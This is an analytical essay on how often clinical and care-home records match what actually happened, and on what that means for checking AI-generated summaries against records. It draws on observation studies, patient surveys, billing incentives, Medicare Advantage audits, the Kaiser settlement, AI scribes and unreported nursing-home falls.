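Fictitious entries made up 18% of results before the clinicians received feedback and 16% afterwards. Record accuracy uses only the left-hand column, dividing correct entries by correct plus fictitious ones. If the 18% is a share of all four results, as the design suggests, correct entries and record accuracy can each be at most 82%. Record accuracy would be lower if clinicians left some tasks unrecorded, whether or not they had done them. For example, if 45% of results were correct entries, it would be 45/63, or 71%.

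The clinicians saw charts comparing their notes with their behaviour, and each had a coaching call with a physician, but false entries fell only from 18% to 16%. The fall was statistically significant but too small for managers to rely on such feedback to fix the record.

These clinicians had volunteered, and they knew that four actors would visit them over 18 months. Suspicion does not seem to have altered the results much. Schwartz and colleagues emailed the clinicians after each visit. The clinicians suspected an actor in 19 cases, believed the patient was real in 73, and did not reply in the rest. Neither their answers nor their failure to reply predicted how well they had performed. A hidden microphone cannot pick up a silent examination, which is a more serious limit, though the actors' checklists help with that. An actor with a scripted backache also cannot show how a doctor writes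 about a frail patient with six conditions.

### Recordings that start from the conversation

An Australian study of surgical ward rounds seems to give a much better result. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025, *Lost in transcription*) openly filmed 135 bedside encounters with 78 patients at two hospitals. They divided each conversation into points, which senior clinicians graded by importance. Two investigators then looked for each point in the note, which a junior doctor had usually written.

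Of 1,230 major points, the notes recorded 832 correctly (67.6%) and 50 incorrectly (4.1%), and omitted 348 (28.3%). The 32.4% omission rate in the paper's abstract includes the 50 incorrect points. Of the 882 points recorded in the notes, 94.3% were correct.

Some of the 50 errors were dangerous. A surgeon wanted a urinary drain removed because of the infection risk, but according to the note it was to stay in. Another patient complained of feeling sick, but the notes read "denies nausea or vomiting". On average, though, a recorded point looks far more trustworthy here than in the emergency department.

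Much of that difference comes from the direction of the comparison. Treloar and colleagues started from the conversation, so they never counted note entries that matched nothing in it. They would have missed a recorded examination that nobody performed or mentioned, and Berdahl's observers found hundreds of those. The 94.3% therefore measures how accurately junior doctors wrote down what they heard, and is probably higher than the accuracy of the whole note.

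One intern recorded 35.5% of major points correctly and another 88.9%, and interns with more months of experience did no better. A ward's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to any particular note.

For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 visits to 11 clinicians at clinics for US military veterans. (The lead author is Michael Weiner, whereas Saul Weiner led the study with hidden recorders.) Pairs of reviewers then compared each visit's transcript with the note. Nearly half the notes referred to something the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not verify there. Of the 49 notes, 31 were accurate on issues the patient had raised, but only 21 were accurate on issues the clinician had raised.

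The same reviewers gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy on a standard quality scale. Both results can be correct because a note with one unverifiable sentence may otherwise be good. But a hospital that audits with such a scale could report a high score even if half of its notes contained something that did not come from the visit. Michael Weiner and colleagues suspect that templates are a likely cause. Their sample is small, and they counted notes rather than statements, so their figures cannot be used as a measure of record accuracy.

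*Documentation of Extended Focused Assessment with Sonography in Trauma* (2026) covers 335 trauma patients whose ultrasound scans were observed by researchers. Documentation was often incomplete, and scans were more likely to be documented when the patient was severely ill or the scan showed something abnormal. A database built from those records would make trauma scans look more likely to find injuries than they are.

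### What patients notice

Patients can check far more notes than any research team, and they were present at the events the notes describe. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems that let people read their notes online. Of 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake other than a typing error. Of these, 42.3% considered it serious.

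Bell and colleagues classified 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients called very serious. Diagnoses (98) and medical history (85) were the largest groups. Another 24 descriptions concerned the physical examination, including examinations that patients said had never happened, and 24 more concerned conversations that the patient did not remember having, such as a discussion of a procedure's risks. One patient complained that a cardiologist repeatedly recorded denials of symptoms "that he never asked me about". Berdahl's recorders picked up the same kind of error, but these patients reported it without a checklist.

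Nobody checked these reports against the notes or the visits, and some may reflect disagreement or faulty memory. Only 21.7% of invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. But patients may also have missed mistakes, since 30.9% of respondents who worked in health care reported one, compared with 19.4% of the others. Health care workers may be more critical, but they are also better able to recognize a wrong dose or diagnosis.

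The 21.1% is a share of people, and it rises with the number of notes they had read. Of those who had read one note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. The figure therefore cannot be converted into an accuracy rate for notes, let alone for individual statements. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* (2022) reports a similar share, with 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) noticing errors in their records.

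Rates are higher in mental health care. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey of Swedish patients published in 2023, half of the 3,131 mental health respondents reported an error and about a third reported an omission. About 41% of those who had found a problem did nothing about it. An organisation that judges its records by counting patients' correction requests will therefore miss many of the errors patients notice.

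Where patients can comment on their records, many use the comments to correct them. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyses 1,655 comments that patients left on their own records. In 590 of them (35.7%), patients pointed out errors or missing information, or disagreed with an entry. One comment corrected a right foot to a left. Such comments can't be used to estimate an error rate, since patients with nothing to correct have less reason to write, but each points to a specific entry that someone can investigate.

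### Meals and weights in nursing homes

The studies closest to the invented night log concern food and drink. *Nutritional Intake in Nursing Home Residents* (Huffman, 2000) summarises an experiment by Simmons and Reuben with 56 residents over nine meals each. Researchers estimated how much each resident ate and drank, both by watching and from photographs of the tray before and after the meal. Average intake was 58.9% of what was served according to the observers, 58.2% based on the photographs, and 79.3% according to the staff's charts.

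The less a resident ate, the more the charts overstated their intake. Under US rules, staff had to assess any resident whose records showed them eating 75% or less of the food at most meals. The researchers found 36 residents who ate this little, and the staff's records missed 19 of them.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often a chart was right when it showed a resident eating enough. Twenty of the 56 residents were eating enough. If staff recorded all 20 correctly, the charts would show 39 residents eating enough (the 20 plus the 19 they missed), so at most 51% of those entries would be right. A later study summarized in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Related Studies* gives a worse result. Researchers judged that 55 of 75 residents were at risk from eating and drinking too little, and staff missed 27 of them. By the same reasoning, at most 20 of 47 reassuring records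 were right, or 43%.

So in homes like these, a statement that a resident "is eating well" can pass a grounding check and still be about as reliable as a coin toss. The studies are more than 20 years old and involved few residents, so a home today should not rely on their figures. But it could copy the method cheaply. The cameras for all 56 residents cost about $630, and one person can rate the photographs after the meal.

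Weight charts are a better source, but they are also biased. VUMC describes a study in which researchers used a standard procedure to weigh 90 residents of four homes each month for a year. Staff and researchers recorded a similar number of weight-loss episodes, but the staff's weights were consistently higher and the researchers spotted weight loss earlier. A steady weight on the chart is therefore weaker evidence that a resident "ate well" than it appears.

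Sensors can replace the human observer for some tasks. *Increasing Nursing Documentation Efficiency with Wearable Sensors for Pressure Injury Prevention* reports that manual hospital records contained 31% of the expected entries for turning patients to prevent pressure sores, while sensor records contained 82%. These figures measure completeness, not whether the manual entries were true, but an auditor could check those entries against a sensor's log of the patient's position.

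### Why the same habits give different accuracy

Part of the spread in these results has a simple mathematical cause. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, collected studies that compared records with observation, recordings or actors' reports. For each kind of action, it gives sensitivity, the share of performed actions that appear in the record, and specificity, the share of unperformed actions that the record leaves out.

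In one study, doctors recorded only 31% of the smoking advice they gave (the sensitivity), but the specificity was 99%, so they almost never recorded advice they had not given. In another, doctors recorded 70% of the "necessary" actions they took, but the specificity was only 64%, so they also recorded taking 36% of the actions they had not taken.

Record accuracy follows from these two measures and from how often the action takes place. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *b* is the share of visits in which the doctor performs the action, then record accuracy is:

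*a* = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

Even if doctors' recording habits stay the same, the share of entries that are right depends on how often they perform the action. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 64%, an entry is right 89% of the time if doctors perform the action in 80% of visits, 66% if they perform it in half, and 18% if they perform it in a tenth. With the smoking figures, by contrast, an entry would be right 97% of the time if doctors gave advice in half of visits.

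Automatically inserted text probably explains some of the pattern in Berdahl's table. Emergency doctors have little reason to look into the ears of someone with stomach pain, so if their software inserts a normal ear examination anyway, most such entries will be false. Automatic entries about the abdomen will be false less often, because doctors usually do examine the abdomen of these patients.

### What a pass is worth

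The chance that a passed claim is true depends on three quantities:

- *a* is record accuracy, the chance that an entry of this type matches what happened.
- *p* is the chance that a passed claim really is in the record.
- *q* is the chance that a passed claim is true even though it is not in the record.

A passed claim is either in the record or absent from it. In the first case, which has probability *p*, the claim is true with probability *a*. In the second, which has probability 1 − *p*, it is true with probability *q*. Adding the two gives:

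P(true | passed) = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*q*

The formula assumes that the check responds only to the text, so it passes true and false entries at the same rate. A judge model with VeriFact's instructions, which tell it to treat the record as correct, should come close to this. The formula also assumes that *a* describes the entries the summary uses. If a summary mentions only examinations related to the patient's complaint, the average for all examinations will be too low.

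The table uses three accuracies from Berdahl and colleagues, with *q* set at 0.2 for illustration. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 means eliminating nine in ten of the unsupported claims that get past the check.

| Claim that the doctor performed | *a* | Chance it is true, *p* = 0.90 | Chance it is true, *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any verifiable examination | 0.532 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| An abdominal, urinary or genital examination, in a patient with that kind of complaint | 0.945 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
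| An ear, nose and throat examination, in the same patients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For examinations in general, this large improvement in the check adds three percentage points. Halving the share of false entries in the record while keeping the weaker check would add 21 points, bringing the result to 0.71.

The gain from a better check equals the increase in *p* multiplied by (*a* − *q*), so it is largest where the record is already good. The gain is worthwhile for abdominal examinations. For ear, nose and throat examinations, however, the result falls from 0.182 to 0.180 because the better check replaces guesses that are right a fifth of the time with entries that are right slightly less often.

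The value chosen for *q* has little effect once the check is good. At *p* = 0.99, raising *q* from 0 to 1 changes the result by one percentage point.

Buyers need to be careful not to mistake a supplier's figure for *p*, because suppliers are more likely to quote agreement with human reviewers, which also counts the claims that the check rejected. Suppose 94 of 100 claims are in the record, in line with the hallucination rate of about 6% that Ding and colleagues found. If the check passes 90 of those and two of the other six, *p* is 90/92, or 98%. Without the check, *p* would be 94%. The check then raises the chance that a claim is true from 0.51 to 0.52 for examinations in general, and from 0.90 to 0.93 for abdominal examinations.

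This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so it can understate the check's value. An invented allergy can do more harm than a record of an ear examination that never happened, so a check that removes a few inventions may be worth running even if it barely changes the average. Given these figures, though, a high pass rate is not evidence that a summary is true.

A team measuring *a* should also decide beforehand whether it is testing claims about what staff did or about the patient's condition, since the results can differ widely. Berdahl's observers could see whether a doctor looked into a patient's ears, but not whether the ears were normal. Most people with stomach pain have normal ears, so "ears normal" may be true far more than 18% of the time. But when the doctor didn't look, the entry adds nothing to what a reader could have guessed.

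### How many entries to check

Because *a* ranged from 0.18 to 0.945 within the notes of nine doctors, a single figure for a hospital or care home would be of little use. Each type of entry needs its own estimate, and the estimate should come from local records. For a 95% margin of error of *m*, the number of entries to compare with events is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *m*²

Nobody knows *a* in advance, so the safe assumption is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. At that value, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 96 entries of each type, and a margin of five takes about 384. If a pilot suggests a different value for *a*, the five-point margin takes fewer entries, about 80 of each type if *a* is near 0.945 and about 227 if it is near 0.18.

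Collecting that many entries of one type can take far more consultations than entries. Berdahl and colleagues obtained 33 entries for ear, nose and throat examinations of patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints from 180 consultations. At that rate, 227 entries would take more than 1,200 consultations. Observing only patients with those complaints would reduce this to about 370.

The formula also assumes that entries are independent, which entries by the same writer are not. If each writer contributes *k* entries, and *r* is the correlation between entries by the same writer, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.1, the required sample rises from 96 entries to about 125, from 32 writers, with four entries per writer, and to about 394 with 32 entries per writer. Given how much the interns in Treloar and colleagues' study differed, it makes sense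 to sample a few entries from as many writers as possible.

If the entries in Berdahl's study were independent, the 95% interval for the accuracy of the relevant abdominal examinations would run from about 85% to 98%, and the interval for ear, nose and throat examinations in the same patients from about 9% to 34%. The entries came from only nine doctors, so both intervals should be wider. The two accuracy figures are so far apart that the difference between them is probably real, but neither is precise enough to use for another hospital.

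A smaller sample is enough to separate very accurate types of entry from very inaccurate ones. Suppose an auditor checks 20 independent entries of each type and sets aside any type with fewer than 15 correct. A type that is 94.5% accurate would fail this test less than once in a thousand times, and a type that is 18% accurate would practically never pass. Types between these extremes need the larger samples.

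The auditor should choose the entries at random and decide beforehand what will count as a match. Whoever records the event should not see the note. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Home Care and Medical-Record Accuracy* (Schnelle, Osterweil and Simmons, 2005) recommends that inspectors and quality staff use standardised observation to get information independent of the chart. This can be done without deceiving anyone, but staff who know about an audit may keep better records while it lasts.

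For the invented night log, a home could measure the water left in residents' jugs, or have someone note each visit to a room during one randomly chosen hour. Entries that one carer saved together are nearly always all accurate or all inaccurate (a correlation close to 1), so the home would learn much more from watching one hour on each of 20 nights, with different carers on duty, than from watching two whole nights.

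## Entries written to justify payment

Berdahl and colleagues recorded emergency doctors and found that they typically discussed five body systems with a patient but listed 14 in the note. Few patients needed a review of all 14, but a longer list could support a larger bill. In the US, the fee for a consultation depends partly on the note's contents, so some of the note serves as evidence for the bill.

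### Counting body systems

US doctors bill most consultations at one of several levels, and higher levels pay more. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people. In 1995, the federal agency that runs it and the American Medical Association issued guidelines on what a note must contain to justify each billing level. They issued a second version in 1997, and doctors could use either.

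Both versions relied heavily on counting. A "complete" review of symptoms had to cover at least ten of 14 listed body systems. The doctor could write out the systems with relevant findings and note that all others were negative, as Berdahl's doctors often did. Under the 1995 version, a comprehensive examination covered at least eight systems. The 1997 version listed individual steps, such as listening to the heart or looking at the eardrums, and doctors were expected to document at least two steps in each of nine areas. An emergency doctor who asked about six systems in a difficult case could therefore lose the top fee that a colleague kept by adding a stock phrase.

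Since January 2021, the billing level of an office or outpatient visit has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time the doctor spent on the patient that day. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* describes this as a shift away from documenting the history and examination. Similar rules took effect for hospital, emergency, nursing-home and home visits in January 2023, except that emergency doctors cannot bill by time. Doctors must still take the history and do the examination that the case requires, but the number of body systems they cover no longer determines the fee.

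Berdahl's study predates both changes. A repeat might find fewer unsubstantiated entries, although a software template can stay in use after the rule that prompted it has gone. The new rules also give doctors reasons to record other things, such as the number of problems they dealt with, the test results they reviewed and the minutes they spent. For an established patient, the top payment level starts at 40 minutes, so a note that gives exactly 40 deserves more doubt than one that gives 34. An AI summary of ten years of notes will draw on entries from before and after the changes, and a reader needs their dates to know which details affected the fee.

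### Payment by recorded diagnosis

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare benefits for a fixed monthly payment per person. The program covered 32 million people in 2023, half of everyone in Medicare. If the payment were the same for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick people and have a reason to avoid them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore pays more for people whose diagnoses predict higher costs.

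CMS gives each group of related diagnoses a number, adds up the numbers for a person's diagnoses, age and other characteristics, and multiplies the total by the plan's base rate. Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month, a woman's age and sex contribute 0.5, and a diagnosis of heart failure contributes 0.3. CMS pays the insurer $500 a month if the diagnosis isn't recorded and $800 if it is, a difference of $3,600 a year. It pays the extra amount even if no one treats her for heart failure.

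Insurers have two ways to find diagnoses without waiting for a patient to seek treatment. One is a health risk assessment, a visit in which a health professional asks about a person's health and daily life. In home visits, the professional often works for the insurer or a contractor rather than the person's own doctor. The other is a chart review, in which the insurer's staff or contractors, sometimes using AI software, search existing records for diagnoses that a doctor did not submit or submitted wrongly. Chart reviews can remove errors as well as add diagnoses, but *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that more than 99% of the reviews in its 2016 data added diagnoses.

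A later report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* (2024), identified diagnoses that insurers had reported in 2022 only from risk assessments or from chart reviews linked to those assessments. No records of other visits, tests, procedures or supplies that year included these diagnoses. They led to an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023 payments for 1.7 million people, or about $4,400 per person.

Home visits made up 13% of these assessment and review records but generated 46% of the money. An average home assessment brought in $1,869, compared with $365 for one at a clinic or other facility. Insurers received payments for 80,130 people whose diagnosis of secondary hyperaldosteronism, an excess of a hormone that regulates salt, came from an assessment or linked review. 74% of these people were diagnosed at a home visit, where there is less diagnostic equipment. Twenty insurers covered half of the people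 in the scheme but received 80% of the $7.5 billion, which suggests that such diagnoses depend on an insurer's practices as well as a person's health.

The report says that a diagnosis without follow-up care may be false, or it may be true and the person did not get the care they needed. Payment data cannot show which explanation is right, or rule out that the care took place but is missing from the data. HHS OIG did not check whether insurers had submitted all their records, and it did not count care that the plans had not paid for, such as treatment through the veterans' health service. It also did not compare the diagnoses with medical records. The $7.5 billion is therefore not an estimate of fraud or of false diagnoses.

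If the woman in the example does not have heart failure, someone should remove the diagnosis, and if she does, someone should treat her. Once the assessment is in her medical record, an AI summary that includes "history of heart failure" will pass a grounding check whether or not she has it.

### An audit with the same limit

CMS audits some of these payments through Risk Adjustment Data Validation. Reviewers sample paid diagnoses, obtain medical records from the insurer and decide whether the records support each diagnosis code. The record must come from a face-to-face visit, and for outpatients the condition must have required or affected care at that visit.

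This audit is a grounding check done by people. The code is the claim, the medical record is the source, and a trained reviewer does the job of the judge model. The reviewers' standard is stricter than VeriFact's, since a diagnosis that appears only in an old problem list can satisfy VeriFact and still fail the audit. But if a home visitor has written "heart failure, continue current treatment", a reviewer can pass the code even if no one has scanned the woman's heart or listened to it.

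CMS identified $12.7 billion in net overpayments for fiscal year 2023 from diagnoses that medical records did not support. This figure is an inaccurate measure of false diagnoses because it includes real illnesses that doctors documented poorly and omits false diagnoses that the records supported.

When HHS OIG recommended restricting payments for diagnoses found only through home assessments, CMS objected that HHS OIG had not determined whether medical records supported the diagnoses. The objection is fair as a reason not to treat the payments as improper, but even a complete audit of the records would not show how many of the 1.7 million people had the diseases. HHS OIG also asked CMS to audit these diagnoses specifically, but CMS did not commit to this. The web page for HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* still lists the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due in April 2027.

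### Diagnoses added after the visit

This kind of audit also gives organisations a reason to change the record to support the code. The US government accused affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and healthcare provider, of doing this. In January 2026, five affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle the case.

According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not submitted for payment. Kaiser then allegedly sent doctors "queries" urging them to add these diagnoses to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit. It also allegedly set targets for individual doctors and linked bonuses to meeting them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente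 to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud claims*, the government put the total at about half a million added diagnoses and roughly $1 billion in payments, or about $2,000 per diagnosis.

No court ruled on these claims. The department called them "allegations only", and Kaiser did not admit liability, according to Bloomberg's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026). In an earlier response, Kaiser Permanente (2022) called its practices "well-reasoned and good-faith interpretations" of the requirements.

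The Department of Justice's *Government Intervenes in False Claims Act Lawsuits Against Kaiser Permanente Affiliates*, from 2021, describes allegations about diagnoses that patients did not have "and/or" that doctors had not considered at the visit. The 2026 statement concentrates on whether doctors dealt with the diagnoses at the visit. In an invented example, a man with mild kidney disease sees a doctor in March about a sprained wrist, and the following January the doctor adds "kidney disease, reviewed" to the March note. A grounding check would pass both "he has kidney disease", which is true, and "his doctor reviewed his kidney disease in March", which is false.

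Additions like this can also make a diagnosis look better supported than it is. If staff find a diagnosis in a 2012 note and a doctor adds it to a 2014 note, the record contains two entries based on one judgement. The addition's timestamp can reveal this if the software stores it separately from the visit date and passes it to the judge.

Much of the government's case concerned things a patient's note would not contain: the queries, targets and bonuses, and the warnings from Kaiser's own doctors and compliance office. The settlement partly resolved lawsuits brought by two former employees. An auditor with only the finished notes could have seen that a diagnosis was there, and perhaps that it was added late, but not why the doctor had added it.

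### AI scribes and higher bills

Software now does some of the work that Kaiser allegedly asked its staff and doctors to do. An AI scribe drafts the note from the audio of a consultation, and coding software suggests diagnoses and billing codes from the finished record. Some products do both. A scribe changes what the note contains, while coding software mainly changes which details end up on the bill.

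Recording more conditions or a more difficult decision can raise a hospital's income without anyone inventing anything. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) argues that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how difficult a decision was, so a fuller note can justify a higher fee. At Texas Oncology, a cancer practice, scribes increased the number of documented diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. The increase could reflect a more complete account of the same patients or "upcoding", which means billing for a more complex case than the facts justify.

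The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom started using a scribe. They compared changes in these physicians' billing with changes in the others' over the same period. Scribe users gained 1.81 relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work) a week, or about $3,044 a year per physician. Scribe users also saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit.

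UCSF gives these weekly gains as 5.8% more units and 2.8% more visits, so physicians would have started from about 31 units and 29 visits a week, or 1.1 units per visit. At that rate, the additional visits would account for about 0.9 of the 1.81 extra units. Roughly half of the gain therefore seems to come from seeing more patients, and the rest from billing more for each visit.

Only the increase per visit raises the question of upcoding, and Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot answer it. Insurers did not deny a larger share of the scribe users' claims, but this is weak reassurance because an insurer can compare a claim with its payment rules and perhaps with the note, but not with the visit. The study is also limited because the physicians chose whether to use a scribe and all worked for one health system. Gains elsewhere may be much larger. *AI scribes, billing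 tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports on an analysis in which one system gained $1,004 per provider a month, about four times the UCSF figure.

Trilliant Health, a company that analyses insurance claims, studied six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points, depending on the system. For established patients, it rose by 7.4 to 11.8 points. Trilliant thinks doctors had probably been billing too little. It considers fraud unlikely because that would require some kind of conspiracy across unrelated organisations.

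These figures are weak evidence about scribes, because the study had no comparison group and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Trilliant said that adoption had accelerated only in the past two years or so. Its earlier research also found that the second-highest level grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and 2023 at physicians' offices not selected for scribe use. Separate hospitals could still inflate their billing without coordinating, if they face the same payment rules and buy similar software. Trilliant's chief research officer, Allison Oakes, allowed for this in an interview for TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, saying that the tools may be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how they are tuned.

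### Anaemia after childbirth

Insurers have made a more specific accusation in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed hospital claims for Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. US hospitals usually receive a set amount for each admission, which goes up if a secondary diagnosis marks the case as complicated. One such diagnosis is acute anaemia from blood loss, which can follow heavy bleeding in childbirth. The analysis grouped hospitals by whether their share of maternity admissions with this code had grown by more than 30%.

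| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: blood transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues argue that if more women had really been anaemic, transfusions would have risen too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because doctors treat many milder cases with iron and keep transfusion for severe ones. Even at the other hospitals, at most about 13% of the women with the code can have had a transfusion. The high-growth hospitals also started at about half the other hospitals' rate, so nearly half of their increase could be catching up. Catching up is a weaker explanation for why their rate then rose four points above the others'.

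A chart audit at one hospital system provides stronger evidence. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity admissions with the anaemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. A local Blue Cross insurer reviewed charts with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% of the coded cases met established clinical criteria for anaemia. If those charts were typical of 2024, fewer than 4.7% of admissions had both the code and anaemia that met the criteria, so more complete recording of real cases could explain at most 4.7 points of the 20.6-point rise.

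This audit checked whether the clinical facts met a definition, not just whether a doctor had written "anaemia" in the notes. It came from an insurer with a financial interest in the result, and the published account omits the number of charts and the criteria. The hospital system was one of the most extreme in the country, so its record accuracy of under 20% should not be applied to other hospitals.

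None of this shows that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues rely on hospitals' adoption of AI tools at the same time, and do not compare hospitals that used the tools with those that did not. People could have produced the same pattern without AI. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that this anaemia is a common finding when hospitals' documentation teams review maternity cases.

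In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents the insurers, followed up with a broader estimate that more intensive coding had cost its members $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The association attributed about 70% of this to secondary diagnoses, which it said software can easily detect because some depend on a single laboratory value (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). But a diagnosis based on a laboratory value may well be true. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding", although she thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

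The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls accusations that hospitals exaggerate illness "unsubstantiated". It argues that hospital patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that changes to the coding rules have affected the figures. It adds that many of the insurers making these accusations describe their own members as sicker when this raises their payments.

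The point about insurers is fair, as the Medicare Advantage figures show, but it does not affect whether hospitals' codes are accurate. An ageing population cannot explain why anaemia codes tripled among women giving birth at some hospitals and hardly changed at others. The association cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But the index is calculated from the payment categories of admissions, which depend on the diagnoses hospitals code, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients' health had not changed.

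Insurers' countermeasures may add to the pressure on doctors to write notes that justify payment. According to Dai and colleagues, in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many claims at the top two levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Doctors who expect this have a reason to add more supporting text, whether or not their original bill was correct.

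### Telling fuller notes from inflated ones

Billing data alone can't settle the dispute, because more complete notes and exaggerated ones both lead to higher bills. Recordings would help, and Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare them with the signed notes. Trilliant Health also points out that scribes create the evidence needed to check a claim.

Such an audit should include consultations without a scribe, to show how accurate the bills were before scribes were used. An independent coder could listen to each recording, without seeing the note, and decide what bill the consultation justified. The change in the average bill would equal the change in the average justified amount plus the change in the average gap between the billed and justified amounts. The table gives invented figures in relative value units per visit.

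| | Without a scribe | With a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Billed | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Justified by the recording | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Gap | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Here the work stays the same and the average bill rises by 0.20. Half of the rise corrects earlier underbilling, and the other half is inflated billing. A study of bills alone would find the rise but could not separate the two. The fairest study would record every consultation and randomly choose which doctors receive the AI draft, so that doctors who like the software do not all end up in one group. Auditors should also report overbilled and underbilled visits separately, because they can cancel out in an average.

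Recordings miss silent examinations, and doctors may say more aloud when they know that software is recording them. Recordings also cannot show whether a diagnosis is correct, since a doctor may state a wrong one. For anaemia, researchers could use the haemoglobin level, a blood measurement that does not depend on what the hospital bills. They would apply the same threshold to all the women who had a test, with and without the code, before and after the hospital adopted the software. Fewer women below the threshold would lack the code if coding had become more complete, and more women above it would have the code if coding had become inflated. Both could happen at once, and the insurers' claims data cannot distinguish between them because the data contain codes and treatments but not test results.

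For diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, the equivalent would be to have clinicians whose pay does not depend on the result examine a random sample of the people diagnosed. The clinicians could test for the disease and ask what treatment each person had received, inside or outside the plan. That would show how many diagnoses were false and how many people had a real illness that nobody was treating.

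## Entries written for inspectors, ratings and legal defence

A US nursing home's published safety figures depend on forms that its own staff fill in. If a resident falls and breaks a hip, a nurse records the fall on a standard assessment form, and the home sends the form to CMS. CMS calculates a fall rate from these forms, publishes it on its Care Compare website and counts it towards the home's star rating. Families use the site to choose a home, so a home that reports every fall may lose residents to one that reports few. Staff face a similar conflict of interest whenever an inspector or a court will judge their care by their notes.

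### Inspecting the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, describes in his influential book *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and many other fields, and how organisations formalised their work so that outsiders could audit it. His later paper *The Internal Control Explosion* describes a shift from auditing outcomes to auditing systems.

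An inspector cannot watch a care home every night of the year, but can check whether it has a policy on fluids, a form for recording drinks and a signature in every box on the form. A home with complete paperwork can pass that inspection even if nobody offered the drinks. In an essay about universities, Power complained of "documentary surfaces" that exist "so that stories of excellence can be told".

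Patient Safety Learning reports that England's care regulator inspected secure mental health wards in Manchester in 2024 and criticised some of them for gaps and missing signatures in their records of 15-minute security checks. The criticism is reasonable because a gap may mean that nobody did the check, but staff can also sign for checks they didn't do. If two wards each miss six checks and only one of them signs for all six, the ward that left the boxes empty will look worse. An inspector can avoid this mistake by comparing the log with evidence that the ward did not write, which a grounding check cannot do if it has only the log.

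### Falls that hospitals billed for and nursing homes left out

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind. The researchers first searched hospitals' Medicare claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for nursing-home residents admitted after a fall with a broken bone, a dislocated joint, a head injury that altered consciousness, or bleeding between the skull and the brain.

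Whenever a resident goes into hospital, the home must complete a discharge assessment. In it, staff report how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment. The researchers matched each hospital admission to a discharge assessment dated within a day of it, then checked whether the home had reported the fall. Of 42,236 falls, the homes had failed to report 18,369, or 43%.

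HHS OIG had already used a similar method to study agencies that provide care in people's homes. Its *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that these agencies left 55% of such falls unreported.

| Share of falls not reported | Nursing homes, 2022–23 | Home health agencies, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| All (number of falls) | 43% (42,236) | 55% (39,900) |
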